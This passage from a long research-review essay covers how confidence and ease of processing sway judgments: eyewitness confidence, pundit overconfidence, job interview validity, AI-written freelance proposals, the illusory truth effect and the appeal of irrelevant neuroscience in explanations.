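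Even the 84.9% figure understates accuracy for a jury's purposes, because it counts as errors the choices of people known to be innocent, whom the police do not charge. When Wixted and Wells left out such choices in three older experiments, accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest confidence level to 97% at the highest, although the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37.

These percentages also depend on how often the suspect is guilty. Most experiments include the culprit in half the lineups, but a 2016 study with the Houston police estimated that 65% of real lineups there contained an innocent suspect. If witnesses responded in the same way but only 35% of suspects were guilty, the accuracy of highly confident choices would fall from 97% to about 95%, which is still good evidence, and the accuracy of choices made with little confidence would fall from 61% to about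 46%.

Researchers usually cannot know whether a real suspect is guilty, so the Houston study estimated accuracy with a statistical model. In the model's estimates, highly confident identifications appeared very reliable. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compared the study with a similar laboratory experiment, in which researchers knew who was guilty, and reached much the same conclusions.

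It is less clear whether high confidence is as reliable after a poor view of the crime. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) describes the findings since 2017 as mixed. Police often show a witness a single suspect soon after a crime instead of a lineup, a procedure called a showup. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026), Mickes, Amendola and colleagues tested this procedure in a laboratory experiment with 229 people. They found that identifications were more likely to be correct when they were both confident and fast.

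People who judge witnesses may give too little weight to a valid statement of confidence. Lebensfeld describes studies in which people read about a witness who had seen a crime in poor conditions, such as bad light. They believed a highly confident witness about as much as a moderately confident one. The effect shrank but did not disappear when an expert testified that high confidence was still reliable. Research has not settled how reliable confidence is after a poor view, so it is unclear whether these readers were wrong.

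Jurors rarely find out whether an eyewitness was right. DNA evidence showed that the eyewitness in Cotton's case was wrong, but only after Cotton had spent a decade in prison. A record of the witness's first statement gives jurors a better cue at the trial.

### Pundits and politicians

Political forecasts are easier to check than eyewitness identifications if the forecaster says clearly what will happen and when. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of such forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he compared the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened. He also measured whether they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. Experts the media often sought out were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

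Tetlock's finding does not show that overconfidence made experts famous. Producers may choose guests who sound certain, but experts may also become more certain once people keep asking for their opinion. In either case, the audience could not easily detect the overconfidence. Tetlock had to ask precise questions and track the answers for years, while a television viewer hears a forecast once and seldom sees a record of the expert's earlier ones.

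In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2022) argue that politicians are in a confidence "arms race" like the one among advisers competing for buyers. They cite an analysis in which the more optimistic American presidential candidate won nine out of ten elections. They note that this may be because candidates with better prospects have more reason to be optimistic.

One experiment separated confidence from ability. Researchers gave people a mathematics test, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their scores. The two groups did about equally well on the next test. Other participants bet money on which group would do better. They favoured the confident group even though they knew that the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, which meant that confidence was no guide to ability.

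Politicians can also make promises too vague to be proved wrong. Moore and Bazerman note that Joe Biden took less risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth. Even when a promise is specific, voters often have to choose before they can see the result, and they may disagree afterwards about whether the politician caused it.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested leaders' assurances unusually quickly. In January 2020 Donald Trump said that the United States had the virus "totally under control", and within months the public could see that it did not. Moore and Bazerman contrast him and other overconfident leaders with those of Taiwan and New Zealand, who gave early warnings and contained the virus. The contrast is weak evidence about confidence, because both places are islands and differed from the United States in many other ways. Moore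 and Bazerman also chose their examples after they knew how each country fared.

Moore and Bazerman advise honest politicians to express confidence in a probability, for instance by saying they are confident there is an 85% chance of a vaccine by the end of the year. In experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, participants found advice of this kind the most credible, while advisers lost credibility if they claimed certainty about something inherently uncertain, such as a sports result. But no single outcome can prove an 85% forecast wrong, so voters would need to see the outcomes of many such forecasts from the same politician to judge whether the probabilities were accurate.

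## Job interviews and applications

Employers, like voters, have to choose between candidates before seeing how they perform. Nearly all employers use interviews to help them decide, and a fluent, likeable candidate can interview well without being good at the job.

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two main kinds of interview. In a structured interview, the employer decides beforehand what to ask and what counts as a good answer, and the interviewer scores each candidate's answers against that standard. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer usually makes up the questions along the way, asks different candidates different things and has no scoring guide.

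### How well interviews predict job performance

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues published new estimates of how well various hiring methods predict overall job performance. Structured interviews had the highest average validity, at 0.42, while unstructured interviews averaged 0.19. These validities imply, by the arcsine formula, that the higher-rated of two candidates is the better worker about 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% after unstructured ones.

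Validity varies widely around these averages. In a follow-up article, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80% of settings. For unstructured interviews, the same range is about zero to 0.40, so a weak structured interview may be no better than a typical unstructured one. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, call this inconsistency concerning and suggest several causes. One is that there are as many as 18 ways to add structure, and employers use about six on average, but not always the same six.

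Interviewers' ratings may predict job performance poorly because interviewers are inconsistent, not because charm misled them. McDaniel and colleagues report that when two interviewers rated the same structured interview, their ratings correlated at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.68 for unstructured interviews. When two people interviewed the same candidate on separate occasions, the correlation was 0.52. Part of the advantage of structured interviews may therefore come from making ratings more consistent rather than from reducing the influence of style.

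### Range restriction

Older estimates for unstructured interviews were considerably higher. McDaniel and colleagues put validity at 0.33 for unstructured interviews and 0.44 for structured ones. Some of the changes in estimates for hiring methods come from newer data, but Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers also corrected too strongly for range restriction.

Range restriction arises because employers have performance data only for the people they hired. Suppose a company hires only candidates who score 8 or 9 out of 10 in the interview. Their scores may not help much to predict which of them will do better, even if everyone who scored 3 would have been terrible. The correlation between interview scores and performance is therefore lower among employees than it would have been among all applicants.

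Researchers can correct for this with a standard formula:

corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the standard deviation of their interview scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. McDaniel and colleagues found an average u of 0.68 from only 14 estimates, which they warned might not be representative. With that value, a correlation of 0.30 among employees becomes 0.42 among applicants.

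The correction makes sense if the employer used those interview scores to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of studies of hiring methods, researchers tested current employees who had been hired some other way. Their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would, so u is close to 1 and the correlation should stay at about 0.30. Sackett and colleagues found that meta-analysts had taken u from the minority of studies that followed applicants and applied it to all the studies.

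Critics replied that range restriction can also be substantial among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the new one and the company hired no more than a tenth of applicants. Most employees have already passed some kind of interview, but if two separate interviews with the same person correlate at only about 0.52, the first usually won't restrict the range of the second very much.

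*Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) questions whether structure helps much. It cites a reanalysis of McDaniel's data that used a different correction for range restriction and put validity at 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.41 for unstructured ones. If Sackett and colleagues are right that most studies need little correction, the 0.41 is probably too high. But the paper also points to signs that journals had favoured studies with good results for structured interviews, which a better correction for range restriction would not fix. The advantage of structured interviews is probably real but less certain than the gap between 0.19 and 0.42 suggests.

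### Supervisors are raters too

In most of these studies, the measure of substance is itself a rating, usually by the employee's supervisor. When a study had both a supervisor's rating and production figures, McDaniel and colleagues used the rating. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.5, and researchers adjust their estimates of validity upwards to allow for this noise.

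That adjustment can't remove a bias that interviewers and supervisors share. If both overrate people who talk confidently, interview scores will correlate with supervisors' ratings even if confident talkers work no better than others. The supervisor may also have interviewed the employee and kept the same impression. An analysis by Swider and colleagues found that first impressions weaken over time but are still strongly related to how people see each other more than a month later (described in University of Florida, 2026). Some first impressions may last because they are right. Even so, interviews may predict an employee's work less well than they predict the supervisor's opinion of it.

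### Impression management

Psychologists call people's efforts to control how others see them impression management. Candidates may promote themselves by talking up their skills and achievements, or ingratiate themselves by flattering interviewers and agreeing with their opinions. They can also dress well, smile and make eye contact.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) combined studies of the tactics candidates use to present themselves well in interviews, including impression management, appearance and body language. Impression management correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with later ratings of job performance. The tactics had a particularly strong influence on ratings in unstructured interviews.

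Interviewers gave impression management much more weight than its correlation with job performance seems to justify. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, though, because measuring performance only among people who were hired can also lower the correlation. If most of them were good at selling themselves, the differences between them in that skill would predict little.

Appearance may matter even more. Martín-Raugh, Kell and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking without words*, combined 63 studies of nonverbal cues in interviews and found a correlation of 0.62 between professional appearance and interview ratings. In a post for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they caution that many experiments use simulated interviews with little at stake. "Applicants" with no job to win may not try hard to give good answers, leaving interviewers little but appearance to judge. However, for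 the tactics they examined, Barrick and colleagues found similar results in experiments and studies of real hiring.

Structured interviews reduce the influence of candidates' self-presentation tactics but do not remove it. In a 2014 review of structured interviews, Levashina and colleagues found that ratings correlated at 0.26 with self-promotion and 0.13 with tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer. Huffcutt and Murphy give the example of an excellent tax accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable candidate. For a sales job, liveliness might deserve a high score because talking to people is part of the work.

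### Confident impressions from random answers

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the year. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. Through their training and a further year of practice, they did about as well as the students it had first chosen. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, cite this case and ask why people still trust such interviews.

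In the first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. The researchers gave the interviewers the student's earlier average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student, whom they did not meet, from the same kind of background information.

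The participants' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 when they had interviewed the student and 0.61 when they had not. If they had ignored everything except the earlier average, the correlation would have been 0.65.

Some participants could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one group, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through. From then on, the interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words were in the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

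The random answers did not make the interviewers less confident. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average agreement that they could infer a lot about the person was 2.85, compared with 2.72 for interviewers who got truthful answers to the same type of question. The NZ Herald quotes Dana as saying that none of the interviewers who got random answers reported noticing anything random. Their predictions were also no less accurate than those of the other interviewers, which suggests that truthful answers had not helped much.

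Dana and colleagues offer two explanations: irrelevant details distract people from good evidence, in this case the earlier grades, and interviewers can fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They describe a job candidate who had the wrong starting time and arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was five minutes early. Her composure despite being late impressed the panel.

Interviews did not make predictions less accurate in the second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one. Earlier grades were also less predictive than in the first experiment, correlating at 0.37. The first experiment covered only seven semester averages and the second only eight, so the figures depend heavily on which students the researchers happened to recruit.

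The false sense of insight was more consistent. Of the 32 participants who had watched an interview with random answers, 19 guessed that the answers had been truthful, even after being told that half the recordings were random. In the third experiment, 169 students read a description of the methods and ranked the types of interview by how much they would help with predictions. 57% of them ranked a random interview above no interview.

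Dana and colleagues advise against using unstructured interviews to screen candidates. This is reasonable for an employer who already has a strong predictor, such as a good record of past work, but many employers don't. Their experiments did not vary how charming or fluent the interviewees were, so they show that people can feel they have learned a lot from a worthless interview, but not that the interviewee's style caused that feeling.

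### Tailored applications after AI writing tools

Written applications also have style cues, such as how closely a cover letter is tailored to the job. Before AI could write such letters, tailoring took time and thought, so it could reveal which applicants were willing to make an effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a brief proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how well they were tailored to the job and less to general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone.

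Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, employers strongly preferred tailored proposals, while the general qualities made no clear difference to whom they hired, so employers were not simply rewarding good writing. Their preference for tailoring was sensible because the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and workers who spent longer on their applications were more likely to complete the job with a five-star review. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal.

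In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal with one click. The table compares proposals from before ChatGPT with those from late March 2024 onwards, whether or not the workers had used the tool.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average proposal score (of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
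| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Good proposals had become nearly useless for predicting good work. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer to write even scored lower. Employers gave proposals less weight than before, but apparently still too much, since they were willing to pay for good ones.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the tool's launch more closely, using over 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site. The link between tailoring and employers' decisions to contact a worker fell by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who wrote their own letters probably also got less credit for them, although some may have used ChatGPT.

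The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired similar workers, perhaps because they knew the applicants well enough to notice the change. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past reviews on the site. The link between those scores and being contacted rose by 22%. Past reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have any.

To estimate the effect of losing written proposals as a signal of ability, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without them. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, workers competed mainly on price, and the more able ones tended to have higher costs.

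The real market has not clearly got worse in this way. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the five months after the launch, and in Galdin and Silbert's data the completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. Employers may have made up for the lost signal by relying on reputation, or they may have chosen worse workers whom AI then helped to finish the job.

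## Repeated and easily read statements that seem true

An employer reading an application usually cannot check most of its claims. People who cannot check a claim tend to believe it more readily when it is easy to take in, for instance because they have seen it before or because the print is clear. The effect of repetition is called the illusory truth effect. Experiments on it use an unusually clear criterion for substance, which is whether the statement is true.

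### How ease becomes belief

Suppose someone reads that Osorno is in Chile and does not know whether that is true. If they saw the same sentence last week, they will read it faster today. They notice that it feels easy to read but may not know why. Because they are wondering whether the sentence is true, they take the ease as a sign that it is.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling that a claim is easy to process than to what caused that feeling. This feeling, called processing fluency, may also have made students overestimate what they would remember from a smooth lecture. It is sometimes informative, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, but repetition can make a false claim feel easy too.

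A feeling of ease doesn't always increase belief, because what people conclude from it depends on what they are trying to judge. Corneille and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that people asked whether statements were fake news were more likely to say yes if the statements were repeated.

### How much repetition matters

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know whether they were true. One false statement, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and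 then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements did not change. The increase was significant for both true and false statements.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) found in their meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth*, that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.49 standard deviations. Researchers who later planned to update the meta-analysis checked a sample of its papers and found that the papers did not report enough information to calculate the effect without questionable assumptions, which makes that figure less reliable.

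Raw data are now available for many newer experiments. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, combined 59 studies with 12,249 participants. When people rated how true statements were, repetition raised their ratings by 0.08 out of 1, or just under half a point out of six. When they answered true or false, the estimates imply that a typical person called a typical new statement true about 51% of the time and a repeated one about 66% of the time.

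An example analysis on the TED website gives an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.84. This looks much larger than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 partly because it is based on each person's average over many statements, which varies less than ratings of single statements. The database includes only studies with public data, so 0.70 may not be typical of all the research.

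Repeating a statement more often makes it seem truer, but with diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement.

People differ a lot in how they respond to repetition. If the individual effects in Lesche and Stump's rating-scale data are normally distributed, about one person in five is unaffected by repetition or believes repeated statements less. An organisation might want to choose such people as raters, but it is unclear whether they would respond the same way over time. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested 543 people five times over 33 days in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* and found that the differences behaved like a stable trait.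 Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) found very little stability in *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability*.

Almost all of this evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Henderson's doctoral thesis catalogued 181 studies of the effect, all from Western universities, and most of them repeated trivia word for word within a single session. *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) reports that repetition also increases belief in fake news headlines and conspiracy theories.

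### When people know the right answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) asked participants to rate statements and then take a knowledge test. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who later gave the right answer in the test, contrary to researchers' long-held assumption that it would not affect people who knew better. These people knew the facts but apparently failed to use them when rating the statements.

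Fazio and colleagues also compared two mathematical models of how people judge statements. In the first, people consult their knowledge and rely on how easy the statement is to take in only if they don't know the answer. In the second, they sometimes rely on ease without consulting their knowledge at all. The second model fitted their data better. Other researchers reanalysed existing data and found that the models did about equally well, but in their own two experiments, with 324 people, the first model did better. So researchers disagree about why knowledgeable people respond to repetition.

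Repetition rarely persuades people of something absurd. In one experiment, participants rated the truth of highly implausible statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, on a 100-point scale. They had already seen some of the statements five times and the others not at all. On average, they rated the repeated statements higher, but still below the midpoint, and about half the participants rated them the same as the new ones or lower. A rater who knows the subject will probably still reject a plainly false claim after seeing it repeated, though perhaps a little less firmly.

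### Colour and rhyme

Repetition might persuade people for reasons other than making a statement easier to read. They may remember seeing the claim before and assume they read it somewhere reliable. Researchers can rule this out by using new statements and making some easier to read than others.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, each placing a city in a country. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance would predict, and judged the others true about as often as chance would predict. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the effect of repetition found by meta-analysis.

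How easy a statement is to see may matter less when people are judging its content. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied both repetition and colour contrast, using paraphrases so that repeated statements didn't look the same as before. Repetition had more influence on whether people thought a statement was true, and contrast had more influence on how attractive they thought it looked. This suggests that raters can partly separate different kinds of ease, and that clear print helps a weak argument less than the similar feeling of ease might lead us to expect.

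McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, found that participants judged unfamiliar sayings to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour when the sayings rhymed. They compared rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", with versions that replaced a word to remove the rhyme, in this case changing "reveals" to "unmasks". The study used 30 rhyming sayings, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*.

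McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people thought the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally easy to understand, so the rhyme did not seem to work by making the meaning clearer. But the original word may also have been a better choice apart from its rhyme. The replacement, "unmasks", is a slightly odd verb to use with alcohol, and a reader could rate the sentence lower for that.

### Why people might learn to trust ease

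The psychologist Christian Unkelbach argues that people learn to associate ease with truth because the two often go together. One reason is that there are usually many ways to be wrong about something but only one way to be right, so people who err independently tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose people asked to name a country's capital are right 70% of the time and name each of three wrong cities 10% of the time. Two people answering independently will both be right 49% of the time (0.7²) and will agree on a wrong city 3% of the time (3 × 0.1²). If their answers match, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.49/0.52, or about 94%, compared with 70% for one person's answer.

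It is reasonable to believe the repeated answer more in this case. But if the second person copied the first, the chance would still be 70%. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) makes a similar argument with a formal model, in which believing repeated statements more makes beliefs more accurate when a source is usually truthful but sometimes makes errors.

The habit of trusting repeated claims doesn't help people identify true statements in a typical experiment, because researchers repeat false statements as often as true ones. Advertisers and politicians can exploit this habit because they can easily repeat a claim whether or not it is true.

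If people learn to associate ease with truth, they should also be able to learn to associate it with falsehood. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach trained participants with statements that were false when the colour contrast was high, which made them easier to read, and true when it was low. When he then tested them with repeated and new statements, they judged the repeated ones less likely to be true. This reversed the usual effect, although the training had not involved repetition.

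This reversal is harder to produce with repetition than with contrast. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, gave people similar training, then tested them on statements that varied in both repetition and contrast. Participants distrusted high-contrast statements but still believed repeated ones more. They also found it harder to learn that ease meant falsehood when the training used repetition instead of contrast. Feedback can therefore change how people interpret ease, but learning to distrust clear print may not make them more sceptical of familiar claims.

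### Hard-to-read type and careful reasoning

If text that is easy to read makes people less critical, text that is hard to read might make them think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear type, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, pale grey italics.

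Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Hard-to-read type slowed readers slightly but had no effect on how many puzzles they solved. It also did not help any subgroup the team examined, such as people of higher or lower ability. The original gap, between two groups of about 20 students, was probably due to chance.

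This failure does not undermine the illusory truth effect, because Meyer and colleagues did not test whether easily read statements seem truer. It does suggest that an employer won't get more careful judgments by printing applications in a hard-to-read font.

Earlier research suggested that people find a statement truer when its wording is concrete rather than abstract. Henderson tried to replicate this in two experiments and found no effect large enough to be of interest.

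### Foreign accents

A strong accent can make speech harder to understand, so listeners might believe it less even if they aren't prejudiced against the speaker. In 2010 Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar asked Americans to rate trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go without water for longer than a camel. The speakers were supposedly reading out statements that the researchers had given them, so the speakers' own knowledge was irrelevant. Listeners rated each statement on a 14-centimetre line from false to true. The average rating was 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for those with a heavy one.

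The difference is small, and other studies have not always found it. Souza and Markman (2013) found no effect of accent on such judgments in the United States, and neither did Stocker (2017) in Switzerland. But Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) found that British listeners believed Polish-accented speakers less, and that the gap shrank if they had first spent time listening to the accent. The fluency explanation predicts this, since practice makes an accent easier to follow.

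The accent effect may appear in only some studies because it depends on how hard the accent is to understand, or because it is too small for most studies to detect. These results don't show that accents are harmless in real interviews, where listeners can also be prejudiced about a speaker's background or competence, which the trivia experiments were designed to exclude.

### What reduces the effect

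Asking people to judge accuracy the first time they see a statement can remove the effect of repetition. In most experiments, participants first rate something else about the statements, such as how interesting they are. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), some participants rated truth instead. Later, they did not believe repeated falsehoods more than new ones, as long as they had the knowledge to recognise them as false. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) also found no effect of repetition when people had focused on accuracy from the start, whether they had seen a lot of advertising or a little.

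Yet Hasher and colleagues' students rated the truth of every statement from the first session onward, and repetition still influenced them. One difference is that they were unlikely to know the answers, so they had little knowledge to draw on when judging accuracy. Another is the two-week gap between sessions. In 2014 Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that when people rated truth both times, repetition had no effect after ten minutes but had one after a week. After ten minutes, people may remember and repeat their first answer. If so, some of the protection that rating truth seems to give comes from people staying consistent rather than judging better, and it may not last.

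Warnings help less. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the effect to participants and asked them to avoid it, but this only reduced the effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that rhyme had less influence when they cautioned people to distinguish a saying's content from its poetic form. That instruction was more specific than the warning Peer and Babad gave viewers of the Dr. Fox film.

Lesche and Stump cite research in which the effect appeared reliably only when people judged repeated and new statements together. This suggests that people respond to how easy a statement feels compared with the others. Someone who reads applications one after another makes such comparisons all the time.

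## Irrelevant neuroscience, mathematics and profound-sounding nonsense

People tend to believe a claim more when repetition or clear print makes it easier to take in. Technical language is often harder to take in, but it can also get undeserved credit because readers who can't judge it may assume it means something. Researchers have tested this by adding irrelevant brain science to explanations, adding a meaningless equation to research summaries, and asking people to rate sentences that a computer had assembled at random.

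### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate from −3 to 3. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

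Some versions added that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This is irrelevant because every mental process involves the brain, and knowing which part is active doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

The raters were 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but hardly changed their rating of good ones. The students also found bad explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* cautions that the groups may have differed in more than expertise.

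In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tried to fix other weaknesses in the original design. The versions with neuroscience had been longer, and the extra words interrupted the explanation, which could have made it harder to notice that it was circular. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the neuroscience to the end and compared it with equally irrelevant sentences from other sciences. The table shows how much each change raised students' ratings on a seven-point scale in the four experiments.

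| Experiment | Good explanation instead of a circular one | Neuroscience instead of nothing | Neuroscience instead of social science | Neuroscience instead of other natural science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | – |
| 3 | 0.79 | – | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.54 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In the first experiment, an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings at least as much as replacing a circular explanation with a real one. Part of that gain may have come from length, since it was smaller when explanations with neuroscience were compared with ones that had social science sentences of similar length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings separately.

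In these experiments, unlike the original one, adding neuroscience raised the ratings of good explanations too. Students who did well on reasoning tests were somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but the neuroscience influenced them about as much as it did other students.

### Neuroscience or any more basic science

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that the effect is specific to neuroscience. Students also admired the other natural sciences, but sentences from those sciences impressed them less. The researchers suggested that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, so any fact about the brain seems to explain behaviour.

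The natural science sentences may have seemed off the subject, however. One told students that a video in the study "was implemented as a continuous time stochastic process". Another group of students, who rated the sentences in isolation, thought these were at least as good as the neuroscience ones, but that does not show how relevant they seemed next to a psychological finding.

*Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) proposed instead that people like explanations that refer to any more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Hopkins and colleagues wrote explanations for findings in six fields, from social science down to physics, and added irrelevant information from the next field down. For example, one explanation said that male anole lizards bob their heads at other males to defend their territory,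 and the version with more basic science added that aggression goes with higher testosterone. They trimmed other words to keep the length the same.

Their 259 participants rated explanations with the more basic science 1.26 on average, and those without it 1.04, on a scale from −3 to 3. The gap between good and bad explanations was much larger, at 1.23. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each field separately, the effect was clear only when they added neuroscience to psychology. It was weaker and less certain in the natural sciences, and in social science adding psychology lowered the ratings.

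This was modest support for a general preference, and later attempts to find one have failed. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did not replicate it, although some of the materials were identical to the originals. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records another failure in a student project, but this is weaker evidence because the project did not clearly detect even the difference between good and bad explanations.

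The narrower effect of neuroscience on explanations in psychology has held up better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found it again in an online study of 430 people, mainly among those with less expertise. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction with an explanation than on jury verdicts or on how convincing they found something. Irrelevant neuroscience may therefore do more to make readers feel they understand than to change their decisions.

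Raters in the online study were also not very sensitive to substance. They rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some participants with years of academic experience gave circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three.

### Pictures of the brain

Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students thought the scientific reasoning in short articles about brain research was better when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart or no picture. One article linked watching television to mathematical ability. Neuroscience For Kids' *Brain Scans Make Data More Believable* (2008) explains that the articles' claims did not follow from their data.

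In *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, Farah and Hook (2013) objected that a brain image can contain information a bar chart leaves out, such as where the activity occurred. Readers who gave the image more weight may have been responding to evidence rather than to an attractive picture.

The persuasive effect of brain images is doubtful. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and estimated a tiny effect. Neurocritic (2012), describing the results before publication, quotes Farah and Hook as saying that the range of plausible values included zero.

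Images may add little because the accompanying text already mentions the brain. *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (BPS Research Digest, 2013) suggests this about the replications, in which people read a news story about using brain scans to detect lies. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment fits this explanation, since a sentence about the brain raised ratings by 0.88 points and adding a picture raised them by only another 0.05. Pictures may still matter in some settings, as *Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found an effect under limited conditions. But many writers warned that brain images are especially persuasive, and that claim had much less support than the claim about words.

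### A meaningless equation

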